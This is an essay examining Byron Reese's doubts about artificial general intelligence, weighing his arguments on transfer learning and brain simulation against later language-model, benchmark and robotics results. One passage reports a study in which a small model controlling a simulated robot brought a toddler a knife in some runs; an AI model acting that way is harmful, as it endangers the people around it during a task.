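# Byron Reese's doubts about whether and when artificial general intelligence will be built

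## Who Byron Reese is and what he has claimed about AGI

Byron Reese is an American technology entrepreneur, author and speaker based in Austin, Texas. He was chief executive and publisher of GigaOm, a technology research company, and hosted its podcast, Voices in AI. According to GigaOm's *About Voices in AI Podcast*, each episode was an interview of about an hour with one guest, usually a researcher, engineer, philosopher or author. In 2018 he published *The Fourth Age*, a book about robots, AI and whether computers could be conscious. By July 2022 he was running JJ Kent, a company that uses AI to create consumer products. In *Byron Reese on Stories, Dice and Rocks That Think*, Danaylov (2022) called him a "techno-optimist but AI-skeptic". The label fits, because Reese expects AI to make people more productive and even wiser but doubts that anyone will build a machine with the general intelligence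 of a human.

Reese holds technology patents, but he said in This Anthro Life's *The Fourth Age* (2020), an anthropology podcast interview, that he came to AI out of personal rather than professional interest. Much of what he reports about expert opinion comes from guests he has interviewed.

### Narrow AI, AGI and machine learning

Reese complains that people use "AI" for two things with almost nothing in common. He compares the term to the word "pool", which can mean a table game or a place to swim.

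Narrow AI is a system that does one defined task or a fixed set of tasks. *The Case Against a General AI in 2019* gives playing chess and identifying spam as examples. Reese describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "an AI as versatile as a human being" that is creative and can teach itself any new skill. His examples are C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Commander Data in *Star Trek*.

Most of the narrow AI Reese discusses comes from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. He describes it as studying data about the past to make projections about the future. In supervised learning, people have labelled the data with the right answers. His example is a program that receives a million photos marked "cat" and a million marked "dog", cuts them into tiny blocks of pixels, and works out which blocks tend to go with which label.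 It can then score a new photo. In unsupervised learning, the data has no labels, and the program has to find structure in it. Large language models, the basis of today's general-purpose AI, learn mostly in this second way, by predicting the next piece of a text and being corrected against what actually comes next.

Reese formed his views in 2017 and 2018, before such models mattered much outside research. The showpiece of the time was Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game purely by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Everyday systems were much less impressive. Reese said in August 2018 that his airline's phone system failed to recognise his frequent flier number about half the time, and that a computer shown a photograph of a cat might call it a stop sign. He had a stock first question for chatbots,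 whether a nickel or the sun is bigger, and in December 2018 he wrote that none he had met could answer it. (By March 2020 he was saying that this had been true "up until recently".)

Almost nobody expected text prediction to lead to general intelligence. In an interview with the Poggio Lab, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed that in 2015 essentially no one on his team, which was building next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, believed it would. Antikythera's *Transformers* dates the start of modern AI to around 2021. So the systems Reese was judging were narrow, and by his definition there was little room to argue otherwise.

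### What he said in 2017 and 2018, and where

His statements from these years differ a good deal in kind, which affects how much weight a quotation can bear.

- From 2017, Voices in AI. These are spoken interviews in which Reese asks the questions, and a question he puts to a guest is poor evidence of what he thinks himself.
- February 2018, the "AI Minute", a daily talk of about a minute that Reese wrote and delivered. Gigaom's list of the February talks includes one on AGI, one on unsupervised learning and one on intelligence and the brain, but gives no year. The February 12 talk supplies it: in Gigaom's transcript, Reese remarks that the film *War Games* came out in 1983, 35 years earlier.
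- 2018, *The Fourth Age*, with excerpts on Gigaom's site in May. This is his longest treatment. He later said, in Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, an undated podcast interview, that he had not written the book to convince anybody of anything.
- August 6, 2018, an interview with the trade magazine Design News, which Wiltz (2018), in *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, edited for clarity. It has his plainest first-person statements of the period.
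- December 27, 2018, the essay on general AI in 2019, which he wrote for ChangeThis, a series of short essays from a bookseller.

Not all of Reese's remarks are sceptical. In the February 12 talk he called the implications of AlphaGo Zero's self-play profound, and said that ever faster computers were "our best shot" at dramatic new advances in AI. Six months later he told Design News that machines "can do math very fast and that's it". The two remarks are compatible if he meant advances in narrow AI, which seems the natural reading.

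### Three claims of different strength

Reese makes three separate claims about AGI, and it is easy to run them together.

In Reese's opinion, present techniques will not lead to AGI. He told Wiltz that he did not think machine learning could ever achieve transfer learning, the ability to use what was learned in one setting to handle a different one, and he regards that ability as most of what makes humans intelligent. In 2020 he called narrow and general AI completely different technologies and said there was "probably not a link" between them. His best-known line on the subject is that the path of narrow AI leads only to better narrow AI. He said this in the Design News interview to summarize what most of his guests replied when he asked them whether AGI was possible with the techniques of the day, and he plainly agreed with them.

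Reese also claims that nobody knows how to build an AGI. He states this as a fact, and in 2020 he added that everyone agrees on it. He bases the claim on his view that nobody understands how human intelligence works either.

Reese's boldest claim is that AGI may be impossible, a question he left open in 2018. He told Wiltz that if an AGI is possible, it will have to be evolved, because he did not believe that people could engineer it. He saw no evidence that this would happen, but added, "That isn't to say I disbelieve it."

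Different evidence bears on each of these claims. An AGI built by enlarging the methods of 2018 would refute the opinion about techniques. An AGI built by some new method would not refute that opinion, but it would no longer be true that nobody knows how to build one. Building an AGI by any method would show that AGI is possible, whereas no number of failed attempts could show that it is impossible.

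Reese's ChangeThis essay is the source readers are most likely to misread. Its title suggests a case against AGI but specifies "in 2019", and the predictions he makes in his own voice are mainly about that year: big progress in narrow AI, and no machine that passes the Turing test by convincing a person it is human. He then argues both sides of whether AGI is possible, each with full conviction. In the case for AGI, he writes that the only way to deny its possibility is to invoke "some mystical, magical feature of the brain". In the case against, he writes that computers "are as dead as fried chicken" and describes the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. He then gives the believers' reply to Searle and ends without choosing a side. Quoting only one side could make Reese seem certain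 that AGI is possible or certain that it is impossible, but neither case can be taken as his view unless he says the same thing elsewhere in his own voice.

### "People believe different things"

At the end of the essay, Reese writes that smart and knowledgeable people reach opposite conclusions about AGI "because people believe different things", not because one side has special knowledge. He had said nearly the same to Design News in August and gave it as a reason for writing *The Fourth Age*, explaining that he had come to see AGI as more a philosophical question than a technical one.

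In the book, Reese traces the disagreement to three questions, which AI and Faith's review lists with his possible answers. Is the universe made of atoms alone, or of atoms and something else? Are humans machines, animals, or something different from both? Is the self a trick of the mind, something science has no good explanation for, or a soul? A person who answers "atoms", "machines" and "a trick" will tend to think AGI is only a matter of time. The reviewer concludes that the materialist view is as much a matter of faith as any other. This is a stronger claim than Reese makes in his 2018 essay, where he says only that the two camps start from different beliefs and have no real way to reconcile them.

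In interviews he usually reduces all this to one question, whether people are machines. He reasons that if they are, someone will eventually build a mechanical person and keep improving it, and that if they are not, no machine will ever do what a person does. He often points out that nearly all his podcast guests say people are machines, while he estimates that only about a fifth of general audiences agree. When he described the machine view in a draft of *The Fourth Age*, his editor asked in the margin whether anybody really believed that.

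Reese's figures for his guests' views are rough. He said in 2020 that 95 percent believed in AGI, and in the Squirro interview he said 97 out of 100. His 2022 figure of 96 percent was for those who think people are machines, which is a different question. Because he was recalling the views of people he chose to invite, the figures are good evidence that a large majority of his guests held these views, but they show little beyond that.

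The thesis is a persuasive explanation of why some people call AGI possible and others call it impossible, but it explains the rest of the disagreement less well. If about 95 percent of his guests share the core belief, that belief cannot explain why they disagree over whether AGI is five years away or five hundred. The reasoning from "people are not machines" to "no machine can do what people do" also has a gap, and Reese himself supplied the objection in the ChangeThis essay. He wrote on the believers' behalf that even if human intelligence depended on some magical ingredient in the brain, engineers might still reach intelligence by another route. Someone can therefore reject the machine view of people and still expect AGI.

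### What he has said since 2020

In the years after the essay Reese moved from leaving the question open to answering it.

In March 2020 Reese was still undecided, telling This Anthro Life that AGI "may or may not be possible". He said he was "unconvinced" that people are machines, since nobody understands the brain, the mind or consciousness. He put himself among the roughly 5 percent of his guests who rejected the machine view, though he said he did not know it was false, only that he had "no reason to believe" it.

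By October 26, 2022, Reese had dropped his earlier hedge. In This Anthro Life's *How Humans Learned to See the Future with Byron Reese* (2022), he recalled that only four guests on his podcast had denied that people are machines, and said, "I'm with the four." He said that AI of the kind seen in C-3PO or the film *Ex Machina* was "literally impossible". He had used the same words in the ChangeThis essay, but there he attributed them to "some people" and called the claim pretty bold. He told the host that his was a minority view and that the matter was not settled. He also allowed an exception, "unless you can make mechanical people". This exception is large, since making mechanical people is more or less what believers in AGI expect to happen, though Reese spoke of it as an ancient dream in the line of Frankenstein.

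He expressed a similar view in the Squirro interview, which he gave before his book *We Are Agora* came out in December 2023. Asked whether he was in the camp that says general intelligence is impossible, he answered "Absolutely." The reasons he gave sound more like doubt than proof. He suspects that creativity and consciousness are tied to intelligence, and he is "not convinced" that people can make such things in a chip factory.

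Reese's view probably hardened, though he may have thought this all along and kept it out of a book that he did not mean as persuasion. His remark to Design News that he did not disbelieve in AGI and his hedge in 2020 both count against the second explanation. He did not tie the change to any new finding about brains or computers. His reason in 2022 was that people are not machines, an idea he had been describing since 2018 without taking a side.

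OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five weeks after the "literally impossible" interview appeared. Reese responded warmly to language models. On ChatGPT's first anniversary, he and the software executive Brett Hurt published an essay describing the models as an attempt to synthesize all human knowledge into a single source, the next step in a history of information storage that runs from DNA through brains, writing and print (Reese and Hurt, 2023). They called this a promise and "not yet the reality", and they made no claim about general intelligence.

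His latest known remarks on the subject are from March 7, 2024, in This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024). He predicted an "incredible flowering of humanity" once all knowledge is in one place. He also worried that people give language models names and tell stories about them being alive, when such a model is "just a fancy database". That description is hard to fit into his own division of AI into narrow AI and AGI. A database is not an AGI, but a program that will write a poem, explain a tax form and fix a piece of code is hard to describe as doing "one very specific thing", which is how he had defined narrow AI four years earlier. He did not say in the interview whether he considered language models narrow AI or AGI, or whether he still thought AGI impossible.

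## Why Reese thinks better narrow AI will not become general

Reese's case against reaching AGI with the methods of 2018 starts from a view of what intelligence is. He never set the case out step by step, but its parts appear in an excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, in two of his AI Minute talks and in the Design News interview. Together they make this argument:

1. A narrow AI does only what its makers trained it to do.
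2. Joining 10,000 narrow AIs therefore gives a machine with 10,000 skills and no more.
3. General intelligence is the ability to recombine known skills in order to do task 10,001, which nobody has taught.
4. Machine learning studies data from one domain and assumes that the future will be like the past, and this does not produce that ability.
5. So an AGI will need a different approach.

### Ten thousand skills and one more

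In *Is an AGI Possible?*, an excerpt from his book, Reese (2018) asks whether engineers could connect a robot that vacuums rugs, one that picks stocks, one that drives a car and ten thousand more, until they had covered everything people do. He writes that someone could in theory build this Frankenstein's monster, as he calls it, but that it would not be an AGI "or even something like it", because intelligence means combining the 10,000 things in new ways. He compares the AI of the day to a zombie and an AGI to Einstein. Both walk on two legs, but the zombie only wanders around looking for brains, while Einstein learns new things easily.

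In his AI Minute of January 24, which Gigaom transcribed, Reese described Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!* against the champion Ken Jennings, as several narrow AIs packaged together for one purpose. He expected companies to keep building AI this way, so that a household robot might learn to vacuum, then to sweep, then to wash windows. But he said that a person who knows 10,000 things can more or less do the next one without a teacher, and that nobody knows how people do this.

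Whether Reese is right about joined systems depends on how the programs are joined. If a switchboard sends each request to the matching program, he is right almost by definition, because no program matches task 10,001. If the programs can pass results to one another, the collection can do more than its list of skills suggests. For example, a speech recogniser that feeds a translator can interpret a conversation, which neither program can do alone. But something still has to select those two programs, in that order, for a new problem, and none of the 10,000 programs does this. Reese correctly identifies this missing ability but has not yet given a reason why machine learning could not supply it.

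Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the same point in the second episode of Gigaom's *Voices in AI*, telling Reese that "the key to AGI is the 'G'". The institute's program Aristo scored close to 80 percent on fourth-grade multiple-choice science questions without diagrams, but it could fail when someone reworded a question slightly. Etzioni thought such a program might one day answer questions about social situations and still struggle to cross the street.

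People are also worse at task 10,001 than Reese's account implies. A good cook can improvise with an unfamiliar vegetable, but a good pianist who picks up a violin needs years of lessons. Skills transfer to new tasks in degrees, so the useful question is how different a task can be from a machine's training and how much practice the machine needs to do it.

### The trout and the nickel

Reese told Wiltz that transfer learning was "the whole ball of wax". His example was a trout in a river and an identical trout in a bottle of formaldehyde in a laboratory. Asked to compare them, a person would say that they weigh the same, differ in temperature and probably differ in colour. Reese said he could ask 40 or 50 such questions and a person would know the answers instantly, without having had that exact experience. The person combines what they know about fish, rivers, laboratories and things left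 in liquid.

Reese doubted that machine learning could work out how a trout in a river differs from one in a bottle, because there are "too many permutations". A trout has a thousand attributes, including its smell and its chemistry, and any of them might differ between the two. In an invented example, the fish could be in any of 100 settings, which gives 4,950 pairs of settings to compare. Checking a thousand attributes for each pair would mean nearly five million questions about one fish, more than anyone could collect labelled answers for.

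This is a good argument against learning by storing an answer for every case, but it is much weaker against a system that learns what the cases have in common. Someone who knows that preserved tissue loses its colour can answer the question for a trout or a frog without a list of animals.

Reese's question about whether a nickel or the sun is bigger raises the same problem. He put the question to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, in the first episode of Voices in AI (2017). Bengio answered that it is hard because it needs common sense, the general understanding of the world that people pick up as children. A two-year-old knows that a dropped ball falls, though nobody has taught her physics. Books seldom state such knowledge outright, he said, but "you might find some of it implicitly". When Reese asked whether researchers knew how to give computers common sense,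 Bengio said they did not, and that many in his field thought better unsupervised learning was an important ingredient. Etzioni, asked the same question about the nickel and the sun, said that a programmer could easily put in the answer, but that the question stands in for billions of others.

Bengio's suggestion turned out well. Language models, which learn mostly without labels, easily answer both the nickel question and the trout questions. This is only weak evidence of transfer, because both examples have been on the web for years and a model could have learned the answers there. A proper test of transfer needs unpublished problems.

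### How one model came to do many tasks

In the AI Minute of January 25, Reese said he did not think the techniques behind narrow AI would eventually lead to general intelligence, according to Gigaom's transcript. Developers take data that represents one domain, have a computer find the best solution for it, and apply that solution to later cases. He said people do not perfect one narrow thing and then fail at a slight variant of it.

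That was a fair description of a spam filter or a Go program, but by 2020 it no longer fitted the leading language models. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) describes it as the first single model that could do a wide variety of tasks, from translating to answering trivia questions, without training for each one.

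GPT-3 was trained on one narrow task, predicting the next token, but its training text came from almost every domain people write about. A model needs some French to continue "The French word for cheese is", some arithmetic to finish a worked sum, and some knowledge of people to guess what a character in a story does after an insult. It uses the same parameters for all of these predictions, so training favors patterns that help with many of them. A user can then describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with an example or two, and the model continues the text by doing the task, so no one has to build a separate translator and quiz player and connect them.

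Reese was therefore right that combining narrow systems was not the way forward, but he wrongly assumed that machine learning had to stay inside one domain. He had even considered something close to the approach that worked, saying in the Design News interview that you can't necessarily "ingest everything that's ever been written" and have something that passes the Turing test.

Text prediction alone was not enough, though, as the ARC-AGI tests show. These tests use visual puzzles that require little knowledge. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026. Scores rose once developers had models reason at length before answering, beginning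 with OpenAI's o1 and o3. These results would support Reese if he had claimed only that more text would not be enough.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is the nearest thing to a test of task 10,001. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Reese's own definition. The test has 135 small games, 110 of them kept private. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by acting. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so broad reading is of little direct help.

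Players score higher by using fewer moves. For each level, the scorer divides a human benchmark for the number of moves by the number the player took, then squares the result. If the benchmark is 10 moves, a player who takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and a player who takes 100 gets 1 percent.

Humans can solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed all its levels. But OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

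At launch the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100 percent on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard setup in results that ARC Prize released on December 4, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

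In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses the record when it gets long. The adapted score is legitimate, because these are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products, and human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

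On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. It wrote the rules it discovered in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. In a separate trial that let it write code, it played a maze game with guards and wrote a program for navigating, then one for combat, then one for predicting the guards' patrols. Reese had said that a collection of narrow tools would never know what to do with a new task, but in this trial one model made the tools a new task required and decided when to use them.

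Keeping the games private does not stop a company from training a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind, which casts some doubt on these scores. The foundation warned of this at launch and believes something like it happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Its private games are deliberately unlike its public ones, which makes such training harder. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks. Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that machine learning cannot produce transfer at all.

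### From text to a robot's body

Controlling a robot tests whether a model's abilities transfer to a task less like its training on text and images. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on that task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 79 in the firm's earlier test, which uses real robot arms.

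The same model does well in fields that have little to do with robots. Artificial Analysis places it second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge and on a hard set of physics problems, and first in building interactive 3D scenes. Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI employee gave the model's predecessor a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was good. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system built specially for robots (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

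The successes involved a good deal of help, and there were also many failures. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot. Playground reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### What can be said for Reese

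Reese's defenders could argue that Einstein would come home from night school changed, whereas a language model normally finishes a task with the same parameters it had at the start and keeps what it learned in notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a high-scoring ARC-AGI-3 entry that works this way. The agent is not trained on the test games, but it tests guesses about a game's rules and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files.

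These records made a large difference in a simulated trial reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. GPT-6 Astra had to put a block in a box, and it succeeded in all four layouts with a history of its own actions but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

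This is a real difference from human learning, but it does not make the original argument sound. Reese's test was whether a system could do something new without a teacher, and he set no condition on where it stores what it learns. Writing notes that help on later levels of an unfamiliar game is a form of learning. It may work poorly for skills that are hard to write down, such as a delicate grip, and an AGI in Reese's sense would have to acquire those too.

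The uneven abilities of current AI models are a better defence of Reese's view. In the robot contest that 华尔街见闻 describes, four leading general models beat a specialised robot system at following instructions and judging space, but all four did worse than it at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after someone told it to hold the handles. Knowing to use the handles is the kind of everyday inference Reese had in mind with the trout, one that a person makes without noticing.

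In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying failure of transfer. They gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the models often failed to use knowledge with the robot that they had used in writing. Machine learning has produced transfer, but it is less consistent than a person's.

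It is harder to say whether these systems count as the "entirely different way to think about computers" that Reese called for on January 25. They differ a lot from the systems he knew. A single model learns from text about nearly everything, reasons at length before it acts, and uses notes and tools. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, called Astra's shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating", though he added that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that outsiders know little about how the system works. But according to ARC Prize, the model devised the shorthand itself while playing, so it looks like a product of machine learning rather than a replacement for it.

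If a "different way" means anything that was not standard practice in 2018, almost any success would fit the prediction, so it is not very informative. Reese's claim to Wiltz that August is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. He said, "I don't think you can machine learn your way to transfer learning." OpenAI and Anthropic have now used machine learning to achieve transfer learning in unfamiliar games and, less reliably, with robots.

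## The argument that nobody knows how human intelligence works

If machine learning cannot produce a general intelligence, people might still design one in some other way. Reese doubted this in the Design News interview. He told Wiltz that intelligence has no agreed definition, and that nobody knows how the brain encodes a thought, what a neuron does, or what mechanism produces intelligence. "We don't even understand our own intelligence," he said. He concluded that people will not engineer a general intelligence.

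His one exception was an AGI that people evolve instead of engineer. "It will have to iterate itself," he said. He saw no sign of this happening and said he never looks at his iPhone and thinks it is even one billionth as smart as he is. He did not explain what evolving a machine would involve.

The lack of a definition is the weakest part of this argument, because it makes it hard to agree on when someone has succeeded but doesn't stop anyone from trying to build AGI. Reese has a workable definition of AGI, and ARC Prize tests models against a similar one. Not knowing how human intelligence works is a more serious problem, which Reese illustrates mainly with the example of a worm.

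### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Reese reasoned that if scientists knew how a neuron works, they could model 302 of them in a computer and the model would do exactly what the worm does. He said that the OpenWorm project had been trying to do this for 20 years and that its members did not even know whether it was possible. He suggested that a neuron "may be as complex as a supercomputer".

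Reese's date for the project is wrong. According to OpenWorm's own history, the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a proposal to simulate the worm's brain on January 1, 2010, and the project began a year later, so it was about seven years old when Reese spoke. But 20 years is about right for the wider effort. A group at the University of Oregon planned a complete model around 1997 and a group in Tokyo followed a year later, but neither finished. Experts were also too optimistic. David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*.

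The Asterisk essay blames a lack of measurements. In 1986, biologists published a map of the worm's neural connections, called a connectome, made from electron microscope images of dead tissue. Such a map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are, how much input a neuron needs before it responds, or how these things change as the animal learns. Researchers could measure some of this by placing electrodes on living cells, but only for about three neurons at a time.

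Even a perfect map would omit some of the ways neurons signal to each other. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, the junctions between cells.

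Reese instead said that the project's trouble "boils down to" not knowing how a thought is encoded. But copying a worm neuron by neuron only requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs, which better instruments can reveal. Reese was right that scientists lacked this knowledge in 2018, but they were missing data, which they could collect without any theory of intelligence. His claim about the encoding of thoughts has more support. OpenWorm's *Project Background* concedes that scientists can record the activity of neurons but cannot yet understand what it all means.

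### Worm and fly simulations in 2025 and 2026

OpenWorm's model is still simple. It has 302 identical neurons driving 95 muscles in a soft simulated body, according to a roadmap OpenWorm (2026) published in February. In 15-millisecond runs, the body's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's. That is a weak test, because a crawling worm takes far longer than 15 milliseconds to bend once. The body also sends no signals back to the neurons, so the virtual worm cannot feel anything. The project planned to add distinct types of neuron and a sense of touch by the end of 2026. Its long-term goal, according to *The OpenWorm Project* (2015), is behaviour statistically indistinguishable from that of real worms.

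A 2024 model called BAAIWorm does more with fewer neurons. It simulates 136 in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electrical current in and out of a cell), and its body does send information back. But the worm can only zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Its makers also adjusted the strengths of its connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than measuring them.

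Zanichelli and colleagues say that ordinary consumer hardware can easily run worm models. Simulating a worm neuron at the level of detail anyone has tried therefore takes far less computing power than a supercomputer provides, but nobody knows whether those models are detailed enough.

Work on the fruit fly has gone further in some ways, although a fly has several hundred times as many neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly's connectome. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube fired, as they do in a real fly. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. But its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them, and it cannot learn.

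In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when dust builds up on it, and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the shortcuts. The team chose by hand how strongly a few neurons affect the body. A separate controller trained to imitate real flies produces the walking, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

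It is hard to tell how much of such behaviour comes from the simulated brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this by attaching the worm's connectome to a fly's body and training an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The creature walked very realistically, but the researchers called it "biologically meaningless". Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his company's fly is not "a full blown copy of a fly".

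The same doubt applies to the virtual flies that people posted online after the release of a new male fly connectome, which includes the nerve cord that links brain and body. One of them played Beat Saber, a virtual reality rhythm game. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly's creator said it was overtrained on a single song and could not handle others. Mineault also writes that getting an intact connectome to work all the way from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

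Reese's example has therefore held up well. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and nobody has yet emulated even a worm's whole nervous system. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. But Reese's example is about copying brains, which is only one way to try to build an intelligent machine. The digital sphinx is a warning to neuroscientists because its makers produced lifelike walking with a system that did not work like a fly at all.

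### A few laws or many tricks

How much a missing theory of intelligence matters depends partly on how complicated the theory would be. In the AI Minute of February 25, which Gigaom transcribed, Reese gave differing views on this as one reason experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Some think a few laws may govern intelligence, as Newton's laws govern motion, and that nobody has found them yet. Others think the brain is a collection of "intelligence hacks" that researchers will have to work out one at a time. Reese did not take a side in the talk.

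He told Wiltz that the first view is behind the fear of building an AGI by accident, and named the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as someone who holds that view. In *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos argues that a single learning method could acquire all knowledge from data. Reese said you could in theory point such a program at the internet and it would figure everything out.

People who expect a few laws often point out, correctly, that the genetic code is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has up to a quadrillion synapses, which is more than 160,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot list them all. It must contain rules for growing a brain that gets much of its wiring from experience.

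That is a good reason to think the recipe is short, but it could still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. The other camp can also reply that a few hundred megabytes is plenty of room for thousands of separate tricks.

Language models suggest that each camp is partly right, at least about machines. GPT-3 was trained on one simple task, but it learned ways of translating, adding and rhyming that nobody has written down as a few laws. So there do seem to be many tricks, but people did not have to find them one at a time, because the model learned them during training. This is fairly close to what Domingos had in mind, though text prediction alone was not enough.

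### Building without a theory

Reese's argument depends on the unstated premise that people cannot build something unless they understand how it works. This is false as a general rule. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such an engine could be. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was.

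In other cases the theory had to come first. Albert Einstein worked out in 1917 that light can make an atom give off more light of the same kind, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. A tinkerer would have been very unlikely to build one by accident, because a laser produces no beam to improve until more of its atoms are in a high-energy state than a low one. Landing people on the Moon also needed theory, because engineers could not risk crews' lives to find a route by trial and error.

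Trial and error works when attempts take little time or money and a slightly better attempt gives a visibly better result. A mine owner could see which steam engine pumped more water for the same coal. People could build intelligence this way, without a theory, if it is like the steam engine, but they would need a theory first if it is more like the laser.

Neural networks have made it much more like the steam engine. A network starts with random parameters, so its first answers are useless. The training program compares each answer with the right one and calculates, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the parameters a little and repeats the process an enormous number of times. People choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following.

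They also did not need to copy the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in the brain. The entrepreneur Andrew Busey gave Reese a similar history in episode 105 of Reese's podcast, Voices in AI. He said that researchers had dropped the neural networks of the late 1950s because they did so little, and that the idea began to work once computers were fast enough. Busey credited mostly speed and data, and did not credit a new theory of the mind.

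An AI program can even learn to control a nervous system that nobody fully understands. Researchers in Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology let a program activate a living worm's neurons with light and rewarded the program for steering the worm toward a target. It learned to do this by trial and error, without being given a theory of how the worm's neurons produce its movements.

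Building a system before understanding how intelligence works has drawbacks. Developers can read every parameter of a model they have trained, far more than any biologist can do for a worm, yet they often cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. This makes it hard to predict where the model will fail. Trial and error also improves only what someone can measure, and some parts of general intelligence may be hard to measure.

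It is unclear whether Reese would call training a neural network engineering or evolution. It is not strictly evolution, because evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help, whereas training calculates which way to change each parameter. But if "engineered" means worked out from an understanding of the mechanism, as his argument requires, then trained networks are not engineered either. The phrase "It will have to iterate itself" describes them rather well, and it describes AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which had impressed Reese earlier that year, even better.

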